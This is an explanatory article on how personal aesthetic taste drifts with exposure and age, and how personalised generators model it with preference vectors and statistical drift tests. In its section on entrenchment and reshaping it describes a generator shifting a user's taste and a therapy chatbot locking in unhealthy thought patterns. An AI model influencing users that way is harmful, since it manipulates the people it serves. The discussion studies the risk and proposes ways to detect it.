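# How individual aesthetic taste changes with exposure, learning and age, and what this means for personalised creative models

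## What a personalised creative model learns, and why the target moves

A personalised creative model generates text, images or music fitted to one person's recorded preferences. It usually consists of a general generator shared by many people and a small record for each person that steers the output. Users of the image generator Midjourney, for example, look at pairs of images and pick the one they like better. According to Midjourney's *Personalization* help page, they can then add a short code to a request to have those choices shape the result. The choices matter because a request for a cat in a field of poppies leaves out many details, such as the light and the angle. The Decoder's article *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains that, by default, the system filled such gaps with the combined preferences of the Midjourney community. Personalisation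 uses the preferences of the person asking instead.

The same thing happens with prose. Ana is an invented reader, and all the numbers about her are illustrative. She uses a story generator most evenings, and in January she prefers plain prose to ornate. She does not state this preference each time she asks for a story, so the system has to infer it from what she picks.

### From choices to a score

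A program compares stories as numbers, so designers describe each work by a set of numerical features. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used features that software can measure, such as average sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, had a language model grade each passage for concepts such as suspense and vivid sensory imagery. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, trained a neural network to learn the features from the combined choices of many users.

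A preference vector is a list of numbers standing for a person's taste, one for each feature. A positive number means that the person likes more of the feature, a negative number that she likes less of it. To score a new story, the system multiplies each feature by its weight in the vector and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Suppose Ana's vector has two weights, −1.0 for ornateness and 0.5 for suspense, and both features run from −1 to 1. A plain story with ornateness −0.8 and suspense 0.2 scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. An ornate thriller with ornateness 0.6 and suspense 0.6 scores −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, because its suspense doesn't make up for its ornateness.

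Nobody can observe a score directly, whereas anybody can record a choice. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rate sports teams from their results. Under this rule the chance of choosing one work over another depends only on the difference in their scores:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

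If two stories have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being picked. Ana's two stories differ by 1.2, which gives the plain one a 77 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 would give it 95 per cent. The model therefore predicts that Ana will pick the ornate thriller about 23 times in 100 even if her taste never changes, so one such pick gives the operator very little evidence that it has changed.

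People also differ in how strongly a difference in scores affects their choice. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the difference by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, Ana's 77 per cent falls to 65 per cent; at 0.5, it rises to 92 per cent. Doubling both the temperature and every weight would leave all predictions the same, so the method fixes the scale by making the weights add up to one. Without a constraint like this, a period of careless clicking looks like all of a reader's weights shrinking towards zero.

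To learn Ana's weights, the software searches for the values that make her actual choices most probable. Each choice pushes the weights towards the features of the story she chose and away from those of the one she rejected, and the push is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. The push is 0.77 of the gap in features if she chooses the ornate thriller and 0.23 if she chooses the plain story. If she sees only a few pairs and picks the plainer story every time, a more extreme weight always fits slightly better, so the search never settles. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this by penalising large weights. They also show each new user the pairs for which the current estimate is least certain, so they ask for only ten to twenty answers.

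The same method can also use ratings. Marco and colleagues rescale each reader's scores so that her lowest becomes 0 and her highest becomes 1, then pair any two texts that she scored differently. If Ana's ratings range from three to five stars, a four-star story becomes 0.5. The pairs keep the order of her ratings but not the distances between them, so five stars against three counts the same as five against four.

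Once the weights exist, the generator can write several versions of a story and show Ana the one with the highest score. A score shared by all users would serve her badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal reply and another who wants a casual one. A shared score averages their choices, so it rates the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user.

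The weighted sum is a simplification. It implies that ornateness lowers the score of a ghost story exactly as much as that of a comedy, but Chung and colleagues warn that the direction of a reader's preference may depend on the particular texts she is shown. It also leaves out anything the features miss. If Ana cares about irony and no feature tracks it, her choices will change the weights on other features, even though those features didn't drive her choices.

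### Why Ana's judgment is the standard

If a program added up Ana's grocery bill, she could check the arithmetic to see whether the total was right, regardless of how she felt about it, but she could not check a story this way. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes open-ended narratives as lacking ground truths, or independently known right answers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a creative domain as one in which groups of people, rather than a fixed outside standard, judge and select the works.

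A program can check some parts of a story, such as its length if Ana asked for five hundred words. Spangher and colleagues write a preference as a sum of four parts: what a program can verify, what people can put into words, what people share but cannot put into words, and a remainder of noise and personal preference. The remainder is a nuisance for somebody studying what readers agree on, but a personalised model needs the personal preference in it, which the model receives mixed with the noise.

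A change in the person therefore changes what counts as a good output. Unlike the total on the grocery bill, the quality of a story for Ana depends on her taste. If she comes to love long, image-laden sentences, the plain story that suited her in January is a poorer output for her in December, even though the text is the same. A single fixed vector can't represent this change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the term "static-preference assumption" for the usual practice of training a system towards one unchanging reward function, the rule that scores its outputs. They replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in, which may score the same output differently. Ana's judgment remains the standard, but it is now an open question which version of her taste the generator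 should serve.

### Liking and taste

The vector is supposed to represent a person's taste, but each click records a liking. Liking is how much a person enjoys one work on one occasion, as stated in a rating or inferred from a choice. Taste is the lasting pattern in a person's likings across many works. Ana may give up on a plain story one day because she has a headache, even though her taste hasn't changed.

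Music researchers make a similar distinction but use different terms. *Exploring the musical taste of expert listeners* uses "taste" for general evaluative attitudes and "preference" for a direct judgment, typically between two pieces. *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music* treats liking as an ongoing process and preferences as what can be stable. Work on personalised models tends to use "preference" for both the single choice and the vector, which makes it easy to mistake a change in the choice for a change in the vector.

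### Ana in December

In January Ana compared ten pairs of stories, each with one plain and one ornate, and chose the plain one eight times. The generator fitted her vector to those choices and has used it ever since. Such records can last through model updates. Midjourney's *Using the Website* says that a profile made for version 7 of its image model is compatible with version 8.2. Its *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be "fairly stable" by 200. "Stable" here describes the estimate of a user's taste, and the taste itself can still change.

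In December Ana compares ten new pairs of stories and picks the plain one only four times. She has also started abandoning the generator's stories halfway through. The January vector now predicts her choices poorly, and four different histories could explain these ten choices.

Ana's taste may not have changed at all. The difference could be noise, which is variation between a person's repeated judgments that reflects no change in taste. Suppose she has always had a mild preference for plain prose and would choose it in 60 per cent of such pairs in any month. She then has about one chance in six of choosing it eight or more times out of ten, and about one in six of choosing it four times or fewer. About one reader in 36 would get the first result in January and the second in December, so a service with 10,000 readers like Ana would see this some 280 times. If the difference is noise, refitting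 the vector to her last ten choices would only replace one chance result with another. The service should instead collect more choices, including some on pairs she has already judged, and pull the vector back towards a mild preference until a test for change has ruled out noise.

Ana may instead have had too much plain prose. An exposure is one encounter with a work or a kind of work, whether or not the person chose it, and a generator that serves its best guess most evenings might have given her 300 exposures to plain stories since January. Satiation is a fall in liking caused by too many or too closely spaced exposures, and rest often reverses it. Her underlying taste may be unchanged. If so, she needs a few weeks of something else, and the system should keep the January weight for when her appetite returns. If it overwrites that weight, it will still be serving her ornate prose in February,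 after she has recovered.

Her taste may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the generator. Drift is a lasting change in a person's taste over time, whatever its cause. Suppose Ana joined a reading group in the spring, worked through several long Victorian novels, and now enjoys sentences that used to put her off. She would then have an acquired taste, a liking gained through experience for something first found neutral or unpleasant. When repeated encounters alone increase liking, without reward or instruction, psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In either case, the system should give recent choices more weight than old ones and let the weight on ornateness rise, even above zero if her choices support it. A break will not restore her January taste. More data will not help either if the system averages it over the whole year, because the resulting weight will fit neither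 her old taste nor her new one.

The remaining possibility is that the generator caused the change. Suppose that its "plain" stories usually had a few more similes than Ana would have chosen. She got used to them, began to pick versions with slightly more, and the system retrained on her picks. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output affects the choices it then learns from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents the loop by moving the preference vector, in each round, part of the way towards the average features of the model's output. That is an assumption about people, but it makes the danger easy to see. Updating the vector, which was the right response to the reading group, would feed the loop here. An operator who suspects this history should pause the update, mix in stories that the generator did not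 write, and tell Ana what seems to have happened, though she may be quite happy with her new taste.

These histories can also overlap. Boredom with plain stories might be what sent Ana to the reading group in the first place.

### Entrenchment and reshaping

If the generator's similes did change Ana's taste, this is reshaping, in which a model moves a person's taste to where it would not otherwise have gone. In entrenchment, a model keeps a person's taste where it is when it would otherwise have moved. Suppose that without the generator, Ana would have moved on to ornate fiction by the summer. With it, she reads plain stories every evening and seldom anything else, and in December she still picks plain prose eight times out of ten. The vector predicts her choices well, so a company that measured only prediction accuracy would count her as a success.

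An out-of-date vector is a separate fault. There Ana has moved and the record has stayed behind; under entrenchment Ana herself has stayed.

Entrenchment and reshaping are both judged against what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline the natural evolution, and define it as the way a person's evaluations would develop if the system took no action. Because chance plays a part, the natural evolution is a range of possible courses, each with its own probability. A system influences the person if it changes those probabilities. A generator that keeps Ana's taste the same therefore influences her if her taste would otherwise have changed.

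They use the term reward lock-in for influence that holds a person's preferences in place, and they trace it to systems that keep maximising the person's initial evaluations. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns even though he was bound to question them later. The stakes are lower for Ana's prose style, but a generator that optimises for her January vector all year is built the same way. It is hard to establish from her own record whether the generator has held her back, because she lives through the year only once, with it or without it.

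## Telling a change of taste from noise

An operator has to find out whether Ana's taste changed before asking what changed it. Her drop from eight plain choices in ten to four in ten could be noise. How likely that is depends on how much a person's judgments vary while their taste stays the same, which researchers measure by asking people to judge the same works twice.

### Judging the same works twice

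*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) explains that one round of ratings can't separate taste from noise. If Ana gives a story 7 when most readers give it 5, the extra two points might reflect her taste or a passing whim. If she gives it 7 again later, taste becomes the more likely explanation.

Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, tested 76 people aged from 3 to 99. Each person received four sets of eight printed images: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters. They arranged each set from least to most favourite, then repeated the task 14 days later without advance warning.

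The researchers then counted how many places each image had moved between the two rankings. The average would be 0 if a person repeated her ranking exactly, 4 if she reversed it, and about 2.63 if she ranked at random both times. Across all participants it was 1.44. The four kinds of image gave similar results, from 1.35 places for landscape paintings to 1.53 for landscape photographs, but the age groups differed more:

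| Age group | People | Average move, in places |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| 30 and over (mean 41) | 12 | 1.21 |
| Elderly (mean 74) | 15 | 1.69 |

Taste becomes more stable until early adulthood, then gradually less stable. The fitted inverted-U curve accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in stability between people. The rise depends mostly on the 13 youngest children, because the 7-to-9-year-olds were about as stable as the adults. The elderly participants came from an earlier study in Vienna, whereas the others lived in the United States.

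Pugach and colleagues conclude that human taste is rather unstable at every age. However, two rankings a fortnight apart can't show whether a person's taste moved or her judgments were noisy. A four-year-old who loses track of the task will also shuffle the pictures. For an operator, the safer lesson is that some people's judgments vary more than others', so a shift that would be remarkable in a student may mean little in a small child. (Whether taste itself changes more at some ages is a separate question.)

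The same paper reports an average rank correlation of 0.27 between the two sessions, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the eight images moved 1.44 places on average, because the correlation is usually near 0.66 when images move that much. It could be as low as 0.27 only if a few images moved many places while the rest hardly moved. The paper's claim that reliability falls rapidly within days depends on the lower figure, so the claim needs checking against other studies.

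Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a 7-point scale, then again a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.71 for the artworks and 0.80 for the faces. Pugach and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.74 for faces over one week, and correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 for geometric shapes over roughly five months, though the study of shapes had only nine adult participants. All of these correlations are much closer to 0.66 than to 0.27.

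Stability may still decline over longer periods. *Temporal stability and consistency of aesthetic judgments of beauty* (Höfel and Jacobsen, 2003) found that it fell markedly over several months when people judged graphic patterns. Noise should be about as large after two weeks as after six months, whereas drift has more time to build up over the longer interval. An operator could therefore have Ana rate some passages twice in January, two weeks apart, and treat the disagreement as noise. If her ratings of the same passages in December differed from the January ones by much more than that, noise alone would not explain the difference.

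Noise also depends on the work being rated. In *Effects of Image Features and Personal Traits*, Wu, Yan and Huang had 43 adults rate 598 images on two consecutive days and found that they rated complex and abstract images less consistently. If the same is true of prose, Ana's ratings of ornate passages will be noisier than her ratings of plain ones.

### Testing Ana's ratings for drift

As an illustration, suppose that Ana rates ten plain and ten ornate passages on a 7-point scale in January, and the same twenty in December. Her noise has a standard deviation of 1 per rating, which means that about two-thirds of her ratings fall within one point of her long-run average for that passage. The operator calculates:

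gap = average rating of ornate passages − average rating of plain passages

shift = gap in December − gap in January

The gap is a better guide than the ornate average alone, because a generous mood in December would raise both averages and leave the gap unchanged. The gap is also close to what *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity* (Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues, 2020) calls aesthetic sensitivity, the extent to which a feature such as complexity or symmetry influences a person's liking. The researchers measured it twice in the same people and report adequate-to-good reliability.

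We can now estimate how large a shift noise alone could produce. A single rating has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 1, so the average of ten independent ratings has a variance of 0.1. The shift combines four such averages, two from January and two from December. Variances of independent quantities add even when the quantities are subtracted, so the shift has a variance of 0.4. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63.

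If Ana's taste has not changed, the shift will fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95 times in 100, so the threshold at the 5 per cent level is 1.96 × 0.632 = 1.24 points. Differences between the passages don't affect this threshold, because an unusually good plain passage raises the plain average in both months and the effect cancels out.

Suppose Ana's average for plain passages falls from 5.3 to 4.9 and her average for ornate ones rises from 3.2 to 4.2. The gap goes from −2.1 to −0.7, a shift of 1.4 points towards ornate prose. This exceeds the threshold, and noise alone would produce a shift at least this large, in either direction, only about 3 times in 100.

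The test still flags 5 per cent of readers whose taste hasn't changed, or 500 in a service with 10,000 such readers. It also misses real changes. If Ana's true shift were exactly 1.24 points, the measured shift would fall below the threshold half the time. The true shift has to be about 1.77 points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so a result below the threshold is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

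Collecting four times as many ratings halves the threshold, so the test can detect smaller changes. If Ana rates every passage four times on each occasion, the average for one passage has a variance of 1/4, and the average over ten passages has a variance of 1/40. The variances of four such ten-passage averages add up to 0.1, so the standard error falls to 0.32 and the threshold to 0.62.

This holds only if the four ratings are separate judgments. Höfel and Jacobsen found that when patterns were repeated within one task, people answered consistently rather than judging the pattern again. If Ana remembers rating a passage 5 and enters 5 three more times, the repeats add no information and the threshold stays at 1.24. She should spread the ratings over several days, with enough other passages in between that she forgets her earlier numbers.

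The threshold is also proportional to the noise, so the operator should measure Ana's noise instead of assuming it. In *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, 33 people rated 148 artworks for how much each one moved them and rated 20 of them again, which was enough to calculate a reliability score for each person. Ana could rate 20 passages twice within a fortnight. Dividing the standard deviation of the differences between her two ratings by the square root of 2 gives an estimate of her noise per rating, because each difference contains the noise of two ratings. The noise in Leder and colleagues' artwork ratings had a standard deviation of 0.81 (a variance of 0.653), which would make Ana's threshold 1.0 instead of 1.24.

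### Regression to the mean

Suppose the operator wants clear cases, so he has Ana rate a large pool of passages in January and keeps the ten plain ones she rated highest and the ten ornate ones she rated lowest. Selecting passages this way can make her taste appear to drift when it hasn't. A very high or very low rating depends partly on her taste and partly on chance that day, and the effect of chance won't carry over to a second rating. Extreme scores therefore tend to move back towards the average when she rates the passages again, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

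The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two ratings. If the ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, a group of works chosen for being 2 points above average will on average be 2 × the correlation above it next time. Suppose Ana has no preference between plain and ornate prose, and both kinds of passage average 4 across the whole pool. The plain passages that the operator chose average 6 in January and the ornate ones 2. If her taste doesn't change, and the correlation is 0.71, as it was for artworks, he should expect averages of 5.42 and 2.58 in December. The gap would shrink by 1.16 points, almost the whole threshold, and Ana would appear to be growing fond of ornate prose.

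He can avoid this by choosing passages for their features before Ana rates them. If he needs her ratings to choose, he should discard them and collect a fresh set as the January baseline. The same problem arises with groups of readers. If a service retests only the people whose January choices were most extreme, many will seem to have become more moderate by December.

### Mood and context

A mood that affects all passages alike matters little, because it cancels out in the gap between ratings. It also tends to be small. In Leder and colleagues' data, a person's general tendency to rate artworks higher in one week than in the other had a standard deviation of only about 0.18 points. Conditions that favour one kind of work are a bigger problem. Long sentences are harder to follow at the end of a tiring day, so Ana might mark down ornate prose on a Thursday night and enjoy it on Sunday morning.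 How a work is presented matters too. In *Face Attractiveness versus Artistic Beauty in Art Portraits*, average liking for the same landscape photographs was about 7 per cent lower after long presentation than after short.

Suppose Ana's gap varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 0.5, in addition to the noise in her individual ratings. If she does all her ratings on one evening in January and one in December, each evening adds 0.25 to the variance of the shift. The total rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and the threshold from 1.24 to 1.86. Collecting more ratings on those two evenings could never bring the threshold below 1.39, because it would not reduce the variation between evenings. Spreading each month's original twenty ratings over five evenings, with two plain and two ornate passages each time, lowers the threshold to 1.39.

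The operator should also keep the time of day, the screen and the instructions the same, and test again a few weeks after any apparent change, because some shifts are temporary and don't count as drift. Pugach and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues that changed people's preferences among faces and landscapes by showing them some images repeatedly. The effect was gone a week later.

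### Re-rating is exposure

Ana rereads a passage each time she rates it, and rereading may change how much she likes it. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) had people rate 20 abstract paintings, choose between all 190 possible pairs, and then rate the paintings again. Among the 144 people in the analysis, the average rating rose from −0.32 to 0.56 on a scale from −10 to 10, in a session that took about twelve minutes. Kattner and Gast suggest that this increase may be a mere exposure effect. In a second experiment, with faces, the average rating rose from −0.38 to 1.47.

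Repetition raised liking by different amounts for the four painters in the experiment. An unequal rise doesn't cancel out when one rating is subtracted from another, so the gap between Ana's ratings of plain and ornate passages could change simply because she had rated them before. The high correlation (0.92) between the paintings' average ratings before and after doesn't rule this out, because a correlation doesn't reflect a rise that all works share, and averaging over 144 people removes most of the individual noise that matters for Ana.

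Subtracting a standard correction won't work either, because Ana's rating sessions mix two conditions that tend to shift ratings in opposite directions. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings tend to decline when people judge images continuously, while liking tends to increase when they see the images repeatedly before judging them.

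Claus-Christian Carbon and Helmut Leder deliberately used this effect in 2005 in their repeated evaluation technique. They were interested in product design, where people often reject an innovative object at first and come to like it later, so a single rating underestimates its appeal. *Design evaluation by combination of repeated evaluation technique* (Carbon, Michael and Leder, 2008) describes the procedure with eight drawings of car interiors, four conventional and four highly innovative. People first rated each drawing for attractiveness and innovativeness on a 7-point scale. They then went through all the drawings 25 times, each time answering yes or no to a different description, such as "elegant", "overloaded" or "futuristic". Finally, they repeated the original ratings. The session lasted about 25 minutes.

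In the 2005 study, innovative designs became significantly more attractive after this treatment, while conventional ones tended to become less attractive. The later experiments, with 16 and 31 students, did not reproduce that difference, although in one of them the innovative designs became less boring and the conventional ones did not. Carbon (2015), in *Predicting Preferences for Innovative Design*, compares the technique to time-lapse photography because it is supposed to compress weeks of everyday familiarity into one session. He also reports that people with rigid attitudes still preferred the less innovative product afterwards. The comparison with everyday familiarity needs to be tested with a follow-up lasting several weeks, especially as the shifts in the experiment by Park and colleagues disappeared within a week.

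A story service could use the technique to explore whether Ana might come to enjoy ornate prose, but it would be a poor way to find out whether she already does, because the technique itself could change her taste.

### Using passages she has not seen

A service can avoid this problem by giving Ana new passages in December that match the January ones in length, subject and ornateness. For *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, the experimenters built matched sets of portraits by taking two by each artist and putting one in each set. A service could do the same with two passages by each author.

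Using new passages makes the estimate of the shift less precise, because the differences between passages no longer cancel out as they do when Ana rates the same ones twice. The December set may happen to contain ornate passages that suit her better. Leder and colleagues' figures for abstract art give a rough idea of the size of this problem. Differences between artworks in their general appeal had a variance of 0.460, and differences in how they appealed to a particular person had a variance of 1.342, for a total of about 1.8. If Ana's passages vary as much, each rating contributes a variance of 2.8 instead of 1. The variance of the shift then rises from 0.4 to 1.12, and the threshold rises from 1.24 to about 2.1 points. To get back to 1.24, she would have to rate 28 passages of each kind on each occasion instead of ten.

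Matching passages on their average scores from other readers removes at most the differences in general appeal, which lowers the threshold to about 1.9. Most of the variation between passages is personal to Ana and remains. Matching on subject may not help much either. When Pugach and colleagues compared people's first-session rankings of paintings with their rankings of photographs of the same subjects, the two differed by an average of 2.01 places for landscapes and 2.43 for portraits, close to the 2.63 expected from random ranking.

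A service with many readers can give half of them set A in January and set B in December, and the other half the reverse, so that differences between the sets cancel in the group average. For Ana alone, the service can instead include a few of the January passages among the new ones in December. If the ornate passages she has rated before score higher than the new ornate ones, the difference gives a rough estimate of how much the earlier rating raised her liking for them.

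## Predicting how liking changes with repetition

Since rereading can change Ana's ratings, an operator will want to predict whether her liking for a passage will rise or fall, by how much, and after how many readings. Psychologists have mostly studied this with simpler material than stories. They show people words, pictures or melodies different numbers of times and then ask how much they like each one. Liking usually rises over the first few exposures, though researchers still disagree about why. Whether it later falls seems to depend on the material, how closely people attend to it and how well they already knew it.

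### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, began his case for the mere exposure effect with correlations. American high-school students' ratings of seven vegetables had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the tonnage that farmers produced. But farmers may grow more of a vegetable because people like it, so Zajonc had to control the exposures himself to find out whether exposure causes liking.

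In his first experiment, 72 people practised pronouncing seven-letter words that the experimenter described as foreign. Of the twelve words, each person saw two once, two twice, two 5 times, two 10 times and two 25 times, for about two seconds each time, and never saw the other two. The experimenter then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess how good each one's meaning was, from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). People guessed better meanings for the words they had seen more often. Different people saw the same word at different frequencies, so some words sounding more pleasant than others could not alone explain the result. All twelve words scored higher after 5, 10 or 25 exposures than after 0, 1 or 2, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 experiments.

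Words become easier to pronounce with practice, and this alone might have made the guesses more favourable. In the second experiment people therefore only looked at the items, which were made-up characters resembling Chinese. Eleven of the twelve characters scored higher when people saw them more often. Only the third experiment asked about liking. People saw yearbook photographs of men and rated how much they might like each man, and nine of the twelve photographs scored higher when shown more often. A guess that a word means something good is weaker evidence of liking, because a person can make it without enjoying the word.

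Zajonc found that the ratings rose in a roughly straight line when he plotted them against the logarithm of the number of exposures. This means that every doubling adds the same amount:

liking after n exposures = liking after the first + b × log₂ n

Suppose b is 0.2 points for Ana and an ornate passage she has just discovered. Her liking would rise by 0.6 points between the first reading and the eighth, because the number of readings doubles three times. Between the 101st and the 108th, it would rise by only 0.02. Zajonc used the same reasoning to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which people have already met thousands of times.

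The formula never produces a fall. Zajonc himself left open whether there is a number of repetitions after which attitudes get worse.

### What the meta-analyses found

In a 1989 meta-analysis, Robert Bornstein combined the results of 208 experiments on mere exposure and found an overall correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. A correlation of that size accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking, so most of the differences between people's ratings had other causes.

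*Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, by Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, lists the conditions under which Bornstein found that exposure had a stronger effect on liking. Liking increased more for complex items than for simple ones, and more with brief presentations and relatively few repetitions than with long presentations. It increased more when items were mixed than when a single item was repeated. The effect was also stronger when some time passed between the exposures and the ratings, so an operator who asks Ana for a rating straight after her tenth reading may underestimate how much the readings changed her liking. Liking often levelled off after about ten exposures.

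Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, studied the shape of the change. They estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, describe the method as fitting an equation of this kind to the average ratings:

rating = a + b × n − c × n²

When b and c are both positive, the rating rises to a peak at n = b / (2c) and then falls, forming an inverted U. Montoya and colleagues found this shape overall and for all visual material, but not for sounds. It also appeared for presentations shorter than 10 seconds or longer than a minute, when people gave their ratings after seeing everything, and both for mixed items and for single items shown repeatedly.

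However, the equation can show a fall in liking where none occurred. Suppose liking follows log₂(n + 1), which never stops rising. If the equation is fitted to the values at Zajonc's six frequencies (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25), the best-fitting curve still peaks at about 20 exposures and then declines. A positive c therefore shows that the gains get smaller, but researchers need ratings from well beyond the fitted peak to establish that liking drops.

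### Why liking might rise and fall

Zajonc attributed the rise in liking to reduced wariness. An unfamiliar thing might be dangerous, so people and animals are initially cautious. If nothing bad happens, their caution weakens with each encounter and their attitude improves. He opened his paper with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. The other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

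To test the idea, Zajonc measured how much nonsense words changed people's skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The change shrank as the words became familiar and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. On this account, liking should rise quickly for unfamiliar things and then level off too, with no reason for it to fall later. The account also depends on people being wary of the harmless items in these experiments. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, asked people how uneasy such items made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was only 2.00 for items they had not seen and 1.77 for items they had seen nine times.

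Other psychologists explain the rise by fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. A second look at a picture takes less effort than the first. In the simplest version, people enjoy the ease itself, so liking should keep rising as long as the item keeps getting easier to take in. In a version that Bornstein helped to develop, people notice the ease and look for its cause. They conclude that they like the item unless they remember seeing it before, in which case they attribute the ease to familiarity and correct their judgment. The rise in liking should then be strongest for items that people don't recognise.

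Szpunar and colleagues cite two results in favour of the second version. In one experiment, people judged items they had seen before to be brighter when asked about brightness, and darker when asked about darkness. Reduced wariness can't easily explain this, but people looking for a reason for their sense of ease might well accept whichever one the experimenter suggests. In the other, people saw each polygon five times, for a thousandth of a second each time. They later preferred these polygons to new ones 60 per cent of the time, but recognised them only 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

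Not every study has found the second result. Fox and Burns ran three experiments in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold* and found no effect for unrecognised items.

Daniel Berlyne's two-factor account, from 1970, was designed to explain why liking falls with repetition as well as why it rises. Its factors are habituation, which raises liking by making a new thing more comfortable, and tedium, which grows with every repetition and lowers liking. Habituation is stronger at first, so liking rises. Once the thing is familiar, little habituation remains, and tedium makes liking fall. The account therefore predicts that liking follows an inverted U for new things and falls steadily for things people already know well. Liking should also peak sooner for simple things than for complex ones, because people get used to simple things faster.

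Tedium is hard to predict because it appears irregularly. According to Szpunar and colleagues, some experiments found that liking fell after relatively few exposures, while others found no fall after 80 or more. In a 1972 experiment, liking for reproductions of artworks rose up to five exposures and then declined steadily, but the same procedure produced no decline for nonsense syllables or photographs of men. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that simple things become boring first.

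Mrkva and Van Boven proposed instead that repetition increases liking by making an item more salient, meaning that it stands out more from its surroundings. In a slideshow, an item stands out if it appears more often than the others. If this is right, liking depends on relative frequency. An item shown nine times should gain more liking when the other items appear three times than when they appear twenty times. The wariness and fluency accounts both predict that nine exposures will have the same effect in either case.

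They tested this by showing one group items 1, 3 or 9 times and another group items 9, 18 or 27 times. Liking for the items shown 9 times was higher in the first group, where they were the most frequent. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. In another experiment, exposure was the same for every item, and people still liked an item more when it was dark grey among light grey ones, or the reverse. Salience would also explain why mixed slideshows increased liking more in Bornstein's analysis, since an item shown alone has nothing to stand out from.

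The evidence that salience is the cause is less direct. Mrkva and Van Boven asked people after each slideshow how much each item had stood out, and the answers accounted for about three times as much of the rise in liking as fluency did. But people also rated items that had not been in the slideshow, and they may have given those items low scores only because they didn't remember them.

If the result carries over to prose, a generator can't predict how much nine ornate stories will change Ana's liking for ornate prose without data on what else she reads. Reading nine ornate stories in a month would raise her liking more if she also read three plain ones than if she also read 27.

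### Close and casual listening

Szpunar and colleagues showed how much attention matters. Their 150 students heard some pieces of music several times, then rated how much they liked these pieces and some new ones on a 7-point scale. Half or more of the students in each experiment had a task that made them listen closely, such as naming the lead instrument. The others heard the music quietly in the left ear while they followed a Stephen King story in the right, pressing one button for the word "the" and another for "and". The three experiments differed mainly in how much the material resembled real music:

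| Material | Exposures | Liking after close listening | Liking after casual listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to nine piano notes | 0, 4, 16, 64 | No reliable change | Rose |
| Seven notes on one of six instruments | 0, 4, 16, 64 | Rose slightly, then fell slightly | Rose |
| 15-second orchestral excerpts | 0, 2, 8, 32 | Rose up to 8, then fell back | Rose |

Liking changed most for the orchestral excerpts. Among close listeners, average liking ranged from 3.50 to 4.65 points, and after 32 exposures they liked an excerpt no better than one they had never heard. Casual listeners heard the excerpts just as often, but their liking was still rising at 32 exposures.

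No account explains all of this. Reduced wariness can't explain why liking falls. If the salience account were right, close listeners should have most liked the excerpts they heard 32 times, because those were the most frequent in the set. The fluency account in which people correct for familiarity fits the piano-note results, because casual listeners liked the sequences more without recognising them, while close listeners recognised them but didn't like them more. With the orchestral excerpts, however, recognition and liking rose together over the first few exposures, when people should already have been correcting for familiarity. The two-factor account fits the orchestral results well, but it implies that 64 rounds of counting piano notes should be boring, and those listeners' ratings hardly changed.

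Szpunar and colleagues suggest combining the accounts. For simple, neutral material, they accept the fluency explanation. With richer material, they think people also learn the structure of the piece, and liking rises until there is nothing left to learn and boredom sets in. Research on melodies in a musical system unfamiliar to all the listeners gives some support to the idea that people learn what to expect. PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research* reports that mismatches between what listeners expected and what they heard affected their liking more when they had heard a melody more often. Chinese and American listeners showed similar effects.

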